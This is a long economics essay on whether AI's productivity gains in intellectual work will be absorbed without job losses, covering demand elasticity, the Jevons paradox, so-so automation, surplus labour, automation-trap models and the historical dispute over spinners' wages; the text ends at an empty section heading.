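# Does AI's economic benefit depend on scarce labour? How gains in intellectual work have been absorbed

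## The claim and how to test it

Economists measure labour productivity as output per worker or per hour worked. When a new tool raises it, fewer people can make the same quantity of goods, and for centuries people have worried about the workers no longer needed. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars, and John Maynard Keynes named this worry "technological unemployment" in 1930. With artificial intelligence, the worry has moved to work that consists mostly of reading, writing, calculating and deciding, such as law, accounting, programming and research.

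One common answer is that AI makes this intellectual work faster without reducing the demand for it, so the time it saves goes to other uses. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, holds a strong version of this view. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he expects law, accounting and consulting to end up with more firms and more workers once AI makes their services cheaper.

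Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. At a press conference on the day of the award, Mokyr said that "the main concern about the labor market is not technological unemployment" but labour scarcity, as quoted in The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* Mokyr gave the reasons a few weeks later in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025). Populations are ageing, and people retire earlier and take more holiday, so lifetime working hours have fallen enormously in a hundred years. Women entering paid work made up the difference for three or four decades, but Mokyr thinks that source of extra labour has run out.

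This argument concerns the total number of hours on offer, and it supports the claim about intellectual work less than it seems to. A country can be short of nurses and electricians and still have more financial analysts than it needs. Mokyr's optimism is also conditional. Mokyr told Marketplace (2025), an American business programme, that earlier technological change was slow enough for institutions to adjust, and in the Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), called the recent acceleration a source of concern. Peter Howitt, who shared the same prize, was more worried. In Khaleej Times' *Job-destroying potential* (2025), Howitt warned that AI could replace highly skilled labour and that unregulated markets would not settle the conflict well.

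Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to take over tasks or jobs on a very large scale. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats an earlier forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and gives four reasons why the labour market may not recover as it usually does. AI improves faster than earlier technologies did. It covers many mental abilities at once, so a junior analyst who loses a job in finance cannot easily move to consulting or law, which need similar abilities. It matches weaker performers before stronger ones, so it may shut people out by aptitude, which retraining does little to change. And developers find each model's weak spots and train them away, often within months, whereas older machines left gaps for people to fill.

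Amodei's position on this has shifted somewhat. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as a change of narrative. By June he was again saying that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported no significant effect on the American labour market so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main evidence, which is that unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not worsened for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, relative to everyone else.

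The headline overstates the disagreement. Amodei grants in his essay that AI is probably not displacing jobs yet, so a calm labour market in mid-2026 is evidence against the view that the collapse has already begun, but it is weak evidence about 2029. Unemployment rates can also fail to show that firms have stopped hiring beginners. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites early American evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations.

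### Four premises

Since present figures fit both forecasts, it helps to ask what would have to be true for the optimistic one to hold. It rests on four premises:

1. The time that AI saves has another use.
2. Demand for the output grows at least as fast as productivity.
3. People stay necessary for part of the work.
4. The gains reach more people than the owners of the tool.

These conditions can fail separately. Saved time has another use if workers were scarce to begin with, and is worth far less if they would otherwise sit idle. In radiology, at least so far, demand has held up and people are still needed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review, yet radiologists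 are in short supply, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Besides reading a scan, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, judges how urgent it is, tells people the result, and signs the report.

The premise that optimists discuss least is that the gains will be shared. Employment could hold up while the whole benefit went to the firm selling the software. Cheap production makes goods free to everyone only if the owners of the machines have a reason to give the goods away, or governments can force them to. The Daily Economy's article skips this step when it argues that if AI ever became better than people at everything, goods would be free and unemployment would stop mattering.

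### Output, productivity and jobs

The premise about demand has exact arithmetic behind it. In any line of work,

employment = output ÷ output per worker.

This is true by definition. An office that produces a hundred reports a week at ten per worker has ten workers. If output per worker doubles, it keeps all ten only if it finds buyers for two hundred reports a week.

Whether buyers take up the extra output depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Demand is called elastic when that figure is above one and inelastic when it is below. Suppose productivity doubles, wages stay the same, labour is the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, so the price halves. That is equivalent to about 69 successive cuts of one per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, each cut raises purchases by 1.5%,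 and output grows to about 2.83 times its old level (2^1.5). Each worker makes twice as much as before, so employment rises to 2.83 ÷ 2, or 1.41 times its old level. With an elasticity of 0.5, output grows to only 1.41 times its old level, and the same productivity gain cuts employment to 0.71 of its old level, a loss of nearly three jobs in ten.

The assumption that the price halves is generous. If labour is half of the cost, doubling labour productivity cuts the total cost by a quarter, and a seller with few competitors may not cut its price by even that much. The table compares the two cases, with output and employment as multiples of their old levels.

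| Price elasticity | Output if price halves | Employment if price halves | Output if price falls by a quarter | Employment if price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.54 | 0.77 |

In the second case, jobs are lost even when demand is elastic, unless the elasticity is at least about 2.4. Pass-through, the share of a gain that reaches a later stage such as the price, therefore matters as much as how strongly buyers respond to price. Demand can also grow for reasons other than price, as in radiology, or because incomes rise. Elasticities also change over time, and cotton is the classic measured case.

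Amodei is right that workers who do only the last 10% of a job can produce ten times as much, but they will all keep their jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. If the price fell to a tenth of its old level and the elasticity were 0.5, purchases would rise to a little over three times their old level, and fewer than a third of the workers would keep their jobs.

### The Jevons paradox

People who expect demand to keep up usually appeal to the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he argued that more efficient steam engines would not save coal, and called the belief that they would "wholly a confusion of ideas" (quoted in Schmidt 2026, *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*). An engine that needs less coal for the same work makes power cheaper. Trades that previously could not afford steam then buy engines, and the extra engines burn more coal than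 the better design saves. This seems paradoxical only if one assumes that the amount of work is fixed.

Coal works like labour in the example above, since coal burned equals work done divided by work per ton. When efficiency improves, total use of the input rises if demand for what it produces is elastic enough, and falls if it isn't. Jevons wrote that new economies lead to more consumption "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions. Modern versions of the argument often drop the condition. *Ctrl+Alt+Unemployed?*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, infers greater demand for labour directly from AI making workers more efficient. In response to Slok's "Jevons employment effect", Angelo asks whether people have a large unmet need for legal memos and consulting slides, or already bought about as many as they wanted.

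A more basic difficulty is that the paradox concerns use of the input that became more efficient. That input was coal for Jevons, but it isn't obvious what it is for AI. When Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked Jevons in January 2025, after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released a cheaper model, he predicted that use of AI would soar. This applies the paradox faithfully but doesn't forecast employment. Schmidt, who coaches technology managers, lists several rival readings, including Carlos Perez's view that the paradox applies to computing and data centres but not to software developers. Schmidt himself thinks that good ideas are the scarce resource, and that cheap code will bring more software but fewer developers, because restaurant owners and teachers will make their own. His evidence is thin (a freelancer who runs six projects at once and some tools Schmidt built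 for private use), but the logical point still holds that more software need not mean more developers.

A workable test is to ask what each additional unit of output uses up. If a contract that took a lawyer two hours now takes one, every extra contract still uses an hour of a lawyer's time, so that time plays the role of coal in the Jevons paradox. If software drafts the contract and the client signs it without a lawyer, extra contracts use only computing. The paradox would then predict more data centres, but it would make no prediction about the number of lawyers.

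### The lump of labour

The other standard reply to fears like Amodei's is that they commit the lump-of-labour fallacy. Paul Krugman, quoted in The Daily Economy, defines this as the view that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so whatever a machine does leaves less for people. That view does not fit the record. By Krugman's figures, US output per worker has more than quadrupled since 1952 while employment has tripled, so output has grown more than twelvefold. Farming once employed about 70% of American workers and now employs about 2%. As food became cheap, people spent the money they saved on other things, and workers who were no longer needed on farms found jobs supplying them.

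Some critics wrongly accused Amodei of this fallacy. His essay states outright that there is no fixed lump of labour and retells the farming story in much the same way. He disagrees about why the story ended well. Farm workers could move to factories because threshing machines could not run factories. A machine with roughly the general abilities of a person could take the new jobs too. The amount of work might then grow without limit while very little of the growth went to people.

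It is a fallacy to assume that the total amount of work is fixed, but pointing this out proves less than the people who do so tend to think. It doesn't guarantee that a displaced bookkeeper can do the new work, lives near it, or will earn as much. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI* (2025), Howitt says that earlier general-purpose technologies typically destroyed a lot of jobs and eventually created new ones that nobody had thought of. The people who lose the old jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones.

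### Where a gain can go

Amodei and Anthropic both say that when AI saves time, firms can choose to produce the same amount with fewer people or more with the same number. Firms also have other options. An office of ten analysts whose standard report used to take forty hours and now takes twenty could write twice as many reports. It could write the same number and check them properly, or take on questions that were too laborious before. It could dismiss five analysts or let all ten work half the week. Or the analysts could spend the time on longer and glossier pitches to win clients from a rival office. If the rival has bought the same software and does the same, everyone works as hard as before and the clients are no better off.

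Absorption means what becomes of a productivity gain. Firms cannot choose freely how to absorb a gain, since an office without buyers for more reports cannot do it by writing more of them. Some forms of absorption are also harder to see than others. A count of output would show a doubling in the number of reports but mostly miss an improvement in their quality. In the Aventine interview, Mokyr similarly complains that national income suited an economy of wheat and steel but misses much of what people get from cheap digital services.

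Four questions help establish what happened in a given case, whether the technology is a spinning frame or a coding agent. The first is how far productivity rose, measured in finished output, because speeding up one task can have little effect on the whole job. If reading scans fills 40% of a radiologist's day and software halves the time, the radiologist gets through only a quarter more cases. Even if reading took no time at all, the gain would be only two thirds. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that Amodei also cites, which holds that the steps that do not speed up limit the overall gain.

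How did demand respond, and how much of the growth would have happened anyway? What happened to the number of jobs, and to the people who held them? Who received the gain? Buyers receive it through lower prices, workers through higher pay or shorter hours, the firm's owners through profit, and the maker of the tool through what it charges. These shares can change long after the technology is established, for instance when a supplier with no serious competitor raises its fees.

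## What saved labour is worth

An employer who replaces a worker with software saves a wage. The wage was also somebody's income, though, so the saving doesn't measure what the economy as a whole gains. Suppose the software does exactly the work that the person did, no better and no more of it. Total output then rises by whatever the person goes on to produce, and the economy gives up the resources that go into building and running the software:

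gain to society = output of the worker's next job − cost of the tool.

Labour is scarce when employing it in one place reduces output elsewhere. This definition puts the premise that saved time needs another use into a form that allows some calculation.

Suppose an AI tool replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The tool costs either $48,000 or $5,000 a year. The worker might move to a job that produces $50,000 a year, move to one that produces $35,000, or find no new job. Any new job pays what it produces.

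| Next job produces | Worker's loss of pay | Gain to society, tool costs $48,000 | Gain to society, tool costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | +2,000 | +45,000 |
| 35,000 | 15,000 | −13,000 | +30,000 |
| 0 | 50,000 | −48,000 | −5,000 |

The employer gains in every case, by $2,000 a year with the expensive tool and $45,000 with the cheap one. It compares the price of the tool with the wage, and its accounts leave out what happens to the worker afterwards. The gain to society is the employer's saving minus the worker's loss, so a saving of $2,000 and a loss of $15,000 leave society $13,000 worse off. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to customers, the customers gain instead of the owners and the total stays the same.

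A firm will therefore buy any tool that costs less than the worker's wage, but society benefits only if the tool costs less than what the worker produces in their next job. If the wage is $50,000 and the next job produces $35,000, a tool priced between those figures saves the firm money but leaves society as a whole worse off.

The table covers only one year, which matters because few people stay out of work for good. If the worker is unemployed for one year and then finds an equally good job, society loses 5,000 in the first year with the cheap tool and gains 45,000 in the next. With the expensive tool, it loses 48,000 in the first year and then takes 24 years to recover the loss at a gain of 2,000 a year. The table's zero for an unemployed worker also counts only market output, though people out of work may study or look after a parent.

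A tool can cost society much less than it costs the employer. If a vendor charges $48,000 for software that costs $3,000 to run, the other $45,000 is profit, which passes from the employer to the vendor without using up any resources. Dean Baker, an economist at the Washington think tank CEPR, argues that AI would probably be very cheap for its users if governments did not grant its owners patent and copyright monopolies.

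### So-so automation

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. It divides the effect of automation on the demand for labour into two parts. The displacement effect is the work that people lose to the machine. The productivity effect is the extra demand for people in the remaining tasks because production is cheaper and the economy richer, and it is proportional to the cost saving. The $48,000 tool displaces as much work as the $5,000 tool, but it frees less than a twentieth as much money to spend on other things.

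Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre machines threaten wages and employment more than brilliant ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents even though most people think it is poor. In such cases the loss is larger than the table suggests, because customers also get worse service. Acemoglu and Restrepo's conclusion depends on people still having other tasks to do, which Amodei doubts.

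The same machine saves more money where wages are high and workers scarce, and demand for labour is then more likely to rise on balance. Where labour is cheap and plentiful, the machine saves little and can leave workers worse off. Whether scarcity also causes people to invent labour-saving machines is a separate question.

How much a worker produces in the next job also depends on whether anyone is creating new work that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread across American farms, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity moved into industry, which paid a larger share of its income to workers, and because labour's share within industry rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890.

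Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added back 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, displacement took away 0.70% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%. They infer displacement from falls in each industry's labour share that changes in wages and machine prices don't explain, and they assume competitive markets. If firms in some industries became able to charge more, the method would attribute part of the resulting fall in labour's share to automation.

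### Jobs that pay more than the next one

If a worker earns $50,000 in a job and their next best option pays $35,000, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call the $15,000 difference a rent. Rents can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, bargaining, or an employer who pays extra so that staff will work hard without constant supervision. Higher pay for a rare skill or for dangerous conditions is not a rent.

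Other things being equal, firms automate these jobs first, because replacing a high wage saves more. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this choice is wasteful whenever the tool costs less than the workers' current wage but more than they would earn elsewhere, as in the table's example where society loses $13,000.

The end of an overpaid job can reduce the economy's output as well as the holder's pay. A firm that has to pay $50,000 stops hiring at the point where one more worker would bring in less than $50,000, so the last worker it hires brings in about that much. If that worker moves to a job that produces $35,000, the economy loses about $15,000 of output.

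They tested this with American data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of similar workers, automation hurt wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which fits the loss of jobs that paid unusually well for that kind of worker. Other signs of a rent, such as low quit rates and large pay cuts after a layoff, supported the same conclusion. On average, the automated jobs paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere. That implies that someone who lost a $50,000 job would earn about $37,000 in the next one, close to the table's $35,000.

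Savings from automation raised total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by 3% over the 36 years. The shift of workers into less productive jobs cancelled an estimated 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. On these figures, what firms are willing to pay for automation is a poor guide to its value.

The model assumes that everybody finds another job, so it leaves out unemployment, which would make the outcome worse. It also assumes that premiums are rigid, though in practice some would fall. A worker whose alternative is $35,000 should prefer a pay cut to $47,000 over losing the job, and at that wage the $48,000 tool no longer saves money. Bargaining can therefore block the most wasteful automation. It can't do much against a $5,000 tool, which would be cheaper unless the worker accepted less than $5,000.

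### Surplus labour

Development economists have long studied cases where the next job produces nothing. Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, argued that large parts of the economy in countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica had more workers than they needed. Often half of the dock workers, the petty traders who made a few sales a day, or the young men who rushed to carry travellers' bags could have left without any fall in output. He also described messengers who sat outside office doors and did almost nothing. Businesses kept them on because their only alternative was the charity of relatives and dismissing them would have been immoral.

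Lewis saw an opportunity in this, since a new factory could hire such people at almost no cost to the rest of the economy. For the same reason, replacing them with machines would save the economy almost nothing. He also noticed that private employers would hire too few of them. When people would otherwise produce nothing, it is worth employing them as long as they add anything at all, but a firm has to pay a wage, so it stops hiring when the last worker adds only enough to cover it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the same problem in well-paid American jobs seventy years later. In both settings the wage is higher than the cost to society of the worker's time, so firms employ too few people and, once machines are available, replace too many.

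Lewis did not think machines were the usual source of the labour surplus. He rejected Marx's argument that rising efficiency would keep adding to the unemployed, because in the past capital accumulation had reduced their number.

Surplus labour is hard to measure because people who can't find a job usually do some other work, such as self-employment. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) tested for it by hiring away 24% of the workforce in local labour markets in India for month-long jobs elsewhere. In peak months, wages rose at once and local employment fell, as expected when there is no surplus labour. In lean months, neither wages nor total local employment changed, because the remaining workers took over the vacant work. The researchers concluded that more than a quarter of the labour on offer in those months could not find employment. At least 24% of lean-season self-employment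 among casual workers existed only because they couldn't get jobs.

So the same workers in the same places were scarce in one season and surplus in another, which is a reason to be wary of describing a whole country as short of labour. Unemployment rates can also mislead, since a laid-off analyst who calls herself a freelance consultant may be in much the same position as a casual worker with a market stall.

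### Scarce skills and extra output

The countries Lewis described had too many workers and too few engineers, electricians and administrators. He called skilled labour a "quasi-bottleneck" because he expected governments and firms to train more people once they had the capital to employ them. A tool that supplies the missing skill can be worth far more than the salary it saves. A building firm might have twenty idle bricklayers, each able to produce $30,000 of output a year, but no engineer to design anything for them to build. Software that did the engineering for $5,000 would let them produce $600,000 a year. Bricklaying software would add no output, because the firm already has more bricklayers than it can use.

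High pay in a job is weak evidence of this sort of shortage. Lawyers might earn a lot because legal ability is rare or because licensing rules keep people out, and how much society gains from automating legal work depends on which explanation is right. People's earnings after they leave a job are better evidence.

The formula also assumes that output stays fixed, but AI often does work that nobody would have done otherwise. Software can interpret for a hospital patient at three in the morning, when there may be no interpreter on duty nearby. The value of this extra output belongs on the right-hand side. If that value is $10,000 a year, the $5,000 tool is worth having even if it also puts someone permanently out of work. The $48,000 tool would need $48,000 of extra output to break even if the worker never found another job.

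Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and the results give some support to the idea that cheap tools do less harm than expensive ones. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, it raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs accounted for about three fifths of the lost jobs, and most of the dismissed workers found work again. When AI cost as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 points, even though no firm dismissed anyone, because AI filled vacancies that people would have filled. Cheaper AI did less damage because firms expanded. How far they expanded, and therefore how many people AI displaced, depended on the price elasticity of demand. Because the firms and workers are simulated, the ordering of the results is more useful than the percentages.

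### Whether the displaced find work again

The discussion so far has assumed that displaced workers will have another job to go to. The standard view in economics is that market forces will supply one. Falling wages make people cheaper to hire, and falling prices leave buyers with money for other purchases, as cheap food once did. D'Orlando traces this "compensation theory" back to the first industrial revolutions in *Technological Unemployment in the Era of AI*. He objects that nearly all of it assumes machines can't replace people entirely. Baker accepts a version of the theory for AI, and expects demand for lawyers, accountants and engineers to fall gradually.

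Others doubt that spending will rise by enough. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, wrote in 1821 that replacing labour with machinery "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". More recently, *The effect of AI on jobs*, published in Pearls and Irritations, considers the possible sources of extra spending in turn. Household consumption depends on how much of the gain reaches wages. Firms invest in new capacity when they already expect demand to grow, so investment can't start the process. Exports can make up the shortfall in one country but not in all countries at once. That leaves government spending, which could in principle always fill the gap, though whether it does depends on politics.

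Two models from 2026 formalise the worry about spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that automates a job keeps the whole saving but bears only a small share of the loss when the worker spends less, because that loss is spread across every firm in the market.

To see how this works with the table's figures, suppose ten identical firms sell to a market in which workers spend half their income. One firm replaces a $50,000 worker, who then finds a job at $35,000. The worker's income falls by $15,000 and spending in the market by $7,500, of which each firm loses $750. With the $48,000 tool, the firm saves $2,000 and loses $750, so it goes ahead. When all ten firms do the same, each saves $2,000 but loses $7,500 of sales for every job it replaces. Every firm would be better off if none had automated, but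 holding back alone doesn't help, because a firm still loses sales when the others automate. With the $5,000 tool, each firm ends up $37,500 ahead per job even when all ten automate, so the owners face no such trap.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms normally stop partway. Competing firms automate more than is best for them as a group, even when AI is fairly cheap. In their illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and a great many competing firms automate twice as much as they would if they acted together. A monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

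In an article on the financial website Finviz, the analyst Gerard MacDonell disputes a widely shared essay by Citrini Research that predicted a spiral of this sort. He argues that production generates income, which must go to someone "who is likely to spend it". Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas worked out what happens when owners spend part of their profits in the same market. The problem disappears if the fraction of the saving that owners spend is at least the lost spending divided by the saving. In the example above, that fraction is 7,500 ÷ 45,000, or a sixth, for the cheap tool. For the expensive one it is 7,500 ÷ 2,000, so the owners would have to spend almost four times what they saved. MacDonell's argument is therefore a good one for tools that save a lot of money, but it fails for so-so automation.

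One weakness of the model is that its measure of welfare adds up money incomes and ignores the benefit of lower prices. In the basic version, every firm produces as much as before, so lost spending lowers the price, and customers whose incomes haven't changed get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede the point for the version in which AI also raises output. They also say that displacement has not yet been large enough to make the effect visible. The sign of it would be shrinking profits during large layoffs.

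Of the six remedies they compare, only a tax on each automated task removes the problem completely. In the ten-firm example the right tax is $6,750, the part of the lost $7,500 that falls on other firms. With that tax, firms would still buy the $5,000 tool but not the $48,000 one. A basic income or a tax on profits would not change their decisions, because neither alters what a firm gains by automating one more job. Retraining helps to the extent that it leads to better-paid work. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little.

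That ranking comes from a model with no central bank. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds one. In its model, workers spend everything they earn, while capital owners, the richest 10%, save much of their income. In one simulation, automation raises what the economy could produce by 10% and lifts the owners' share of income from 40% to 43%. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, the owners' total income does not change. Because that same income is now 43% of the economy instead of 40%, the economy must have shrunk by about 7%. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output booms, and workers' consumption drops at first but eventually rises above its old level.

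So the same machines can produce a slump or a boom depending on policy, although Fornaro and Wolf see limits to what a central bank can do. Full employment may require lower real wages while machines take over tasks. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so the adjustment comes through higher prices, and the bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may call for interest rates below zero, which the bank can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which make people cheaper to hire and support their incomes. They say they aren't forecasting a slump.

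### Too few workers, too few jobs, and ageing

Baker has noticed that commentators worry both that AI will leave people with nothing to do and that ageing societies will have too few workers to support their pensioners, without seeing that these fears conflict. The first implies that the economy can produce more than anyone will pay for and the second that it can't produce enough, so both can't be true of the same economy at the same time. If AI did all the work, it would also do the work that pensioners need.

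This is hard to fault as a claim about totals, but it still allows a shortage in one occupation beside a glut in another, or a glut in 2030 followed by a shortage in 2050. Baker also argues that if AI does abolish jobs, budget deficits stop mattering, because inflation comes only from pushing the economy past its capacity. Fornaro and Wolf's results suggest more caution, because in their model prices can rise during automation even while the labour market is weak. Baker's other proposal is to start overtime pay at 36 or 32 hours a week instead of 40, so that people take part of the gain as free time. That would also change the table, because free time that people want has value even though it produces nothing for sale.

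Ageing makes labour scarcer in a fairly predictable way. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) reports that about 17% of Americans were 65 or over in 2022 and that the share should reach roughly 23% by 2050. When someone retires and nobody can take over, a machine that does the job displaces no one. The work would otherwise go undone, so society gains the full $50,000 less the cost of the tool, and nobody takes a pay cut. Countries with the most pensioners per worker also have the most robots per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) suggest that the scarcity of middle-aged production workers may explain why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States.

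In Yango's own model, AI raises wages unless it can replace labour very easily, more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates are based on technology that people have already used, so they are weak evidence about systems that could do most of a job unaided. Longer lives also matter for the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model, because people who expect a long retirement save more, which pushes interest rates down and leaves a central bank less room to cut them if spending falls.

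For office work there is also a mismatch of age and speed. Retirement removes the oldest workers, while Amodei's forecast is about entry-level jobs, and a 22-year-old can't directly replace a retiring partner. A rise of six percentage points over 28 years is about one point every five years, and his forecast extends five years at most. Ageing does create plenty of other work, much of it in care and often for less money. A junior analyst who moves into it goes from earning $50,000 to something like $35,000, and whether society comes out ahead depends on how much the software cost.

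## Whether scarce labour brings machines

If firms brought in labour-saving machines only where workers were hard to find, most of the people replaced would have another job waiting, and the premise that saved time has another use would mostly hold. Economists have long suspected that firms behave somewhat like this. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the cost of labour relative to other inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", meaning invention that uses less of whatever has become more expensive.

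The best-known argument that scarce labour brings machines comes from the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk, who claimed in 1962 that technology advanced faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American labour was scarce. American workers cost more and extra workers were hard to find, so firms had a stronger reason to buy machines. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, quotes Habakkuk and mentions a possible case of the reverse, in which spinners in fourteenth-century China had a sophisticated wheel for hemp but later gave it up, perhaps because labour was too cheap for the wheel to be profitable.

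But firms respond to the wage, and where it includes a rent (pay above what workers could earn elsewhere), they may adopt machines even if the workers they replace have no other jobs to go to.

### The dispute over spinners' wages

Robert Allen, another economic historian, applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen, 2018) restates the argument that British wages were unusually high and British energy unusually cheap, so machines that used more capital and fuel to save labour were profitable in Britain before anywhere else. His main example is the spinning jenny of the 1760s, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once.

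If a spinning jenny saves half a day's work on each pound of yarn, it saves 4d per pound of yarn where spinners earn eight pence (8d) a day, but only 2d where they earn 4d. The same machine at the same price can therefore pay in one country and lose money in another. Allen at first assumed that a spinner with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn in less time. Critics replied in 2011 that if she worked the same hours and spun more, the jenny would have paid in France too. Allen accepted that their assumption was more realistic and rebuilt the model to include related work such as carding, which prepares the fibre. He still found that the jenny paid in England but not in France.

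Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider disputed the wage figure. In *Spinning the industrial revolution*, they described hand spinning as a low-wage, low-productivity job. Their evidence, since enlarged to more than 4,200 observations of daily pay, comes from account books, official wage assessments, and statements by people in the textile trade and by social commentators. *Losing the Thread*, also by Humphries and Schneider, puts the great majority of wages around 1750 below 8d a day. For the same kind of worker, fibre and year, account books show pay about 35% lower than the commentators claimed. Allen's series for the years before 1750 rests on six estimates, all from such commentators.

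Allen objects that many of these records come from workhouses, charities and spinning schools, whose spinners were there because they couldn't support themselves or hadn't yet learned the craft. The business records show how much yarn a woman delivered and what she received, but not how long she worked. Daily earnings in the 1750s ran from 0.2d to 16d, and Allen thinks this range reflects differences in hours. He says he never claimed that the average spinner earned 8d, which was his figure for a full day's spinning. He assumed that she worked 40% of full time and earned about 3.2d, close to what Humphries and Schneider found after 1730.

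Humphries and Schneider doubt that poor women chose to work so little. They argue that spinners worked long hours whenever they had fibre to spin, so many recorded wages do cover a full day's work. Much therefore depends on how much cotton a woman could spin in a day.

Allen offers two new estimates of how long it took to spin a pound of cotton by hand. Richard Guest, writing in 1823, put the cost of spinning a pound of coarse cotton in 1760 at 9d. Allen divides this by the daily pay of female servants, about 8.3d, and gets 1.09 days of work per pound. A report by the US Commissioner of Labor in 1899 implies 1.15 days. Humphries and Schneider point out that Guest also said how many helpers a weaver needed, which implies a much slower pace. They also doubt that the American investigators could have found anyone who remembered spinning cotton by hand. They prefer Thomas Jefferson's measurements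 of the enslaved women who spun for him, who averaged half a pound of cotton a day. The last column of the table shows what a spinner working at each pace would earn at Guest's price.

| Evidence | Who relies on it | Pounds of cotton per day | Daily pay at 9d a pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's price and servants' pay | Allen | 0.92 | 8.3d |
| US report of 1899 | Allen | 0.87 | 7.8d |
| Guest's count of helpers | Humphries and Schneider | 0.57 | 5.1d |
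| Jefferson's measurements | Humphries and Schneider | 0.50 | 4.5d |

The first row can't show that spinners were well paid, because it assumes they earned the same as servants. The American report is a real but shaky check on that row.

The table also suggests that the dispute over daily wages matters less than it seems. A pound of yarn costs the merchant 9d in every row. A slow spinner on low daily pay can be as expensive per pound as a quick one on high daily pay, and a machine that doubled the output of either would save the same amount per pound. As Humphries and Schneider note, merchants paid by the pound and had little reason to care whether the spinning took one day or two. A high or rising price per pound could have prompted invention, whatever the daily wage.

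They found no upward trend in their 2,187 observations of piece rates, and no jump around 1760. Allen had earlier reported that daily earnings peaked at 12d around the time of the great spinning inventions, but he left that peak out in 2018, and without it his series is flat from 1750 to 1779. This evidence seriously weakens the case that high wages explain the timing of the inventions. It is weaker evidence about cotton, which makes up very little of their data, and they grant that some yarn, especially cotton, was hard to get in certain regions. It also doesn't settle the comparison with France, which would require records of what French spinners were actually paid.

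In a rival view, cheap labour attracted the machines. Adults found early jennies awkward, while children of nine to twelve managed them well, so Humphries and Schneider think the jenny was meant to make children more productive. Humphries (2011) argues more broadly in *The Lure of Aggregates and the Pitfalls of the Patriarchal Perspective* that Allen's account rests on men's wages and that cheap, compliant women and children gave employers a motive to mechanise. Allen accepts this for the power loom, which replaced well-paid men with low-paid women. For the jenny, he answers that women did the spinning before and after its introduction, so the less they earned, the less a machine could save.

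High pay may also reflect better work. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, in *Precocious Albion*, argue that British workers were better fed and more productive than French ones, so an hour of British work may not have been expensive for what it produced. They quote the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who thought labour "generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest". They also note that Young found spinning jennies in 1807 around Witney, a low-wage district far from coal. Some famous inventions of the period, they add, such as gas lighting and the marine chronometer, are hard to describe as labour-saving.

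### When scarcity encourages technology

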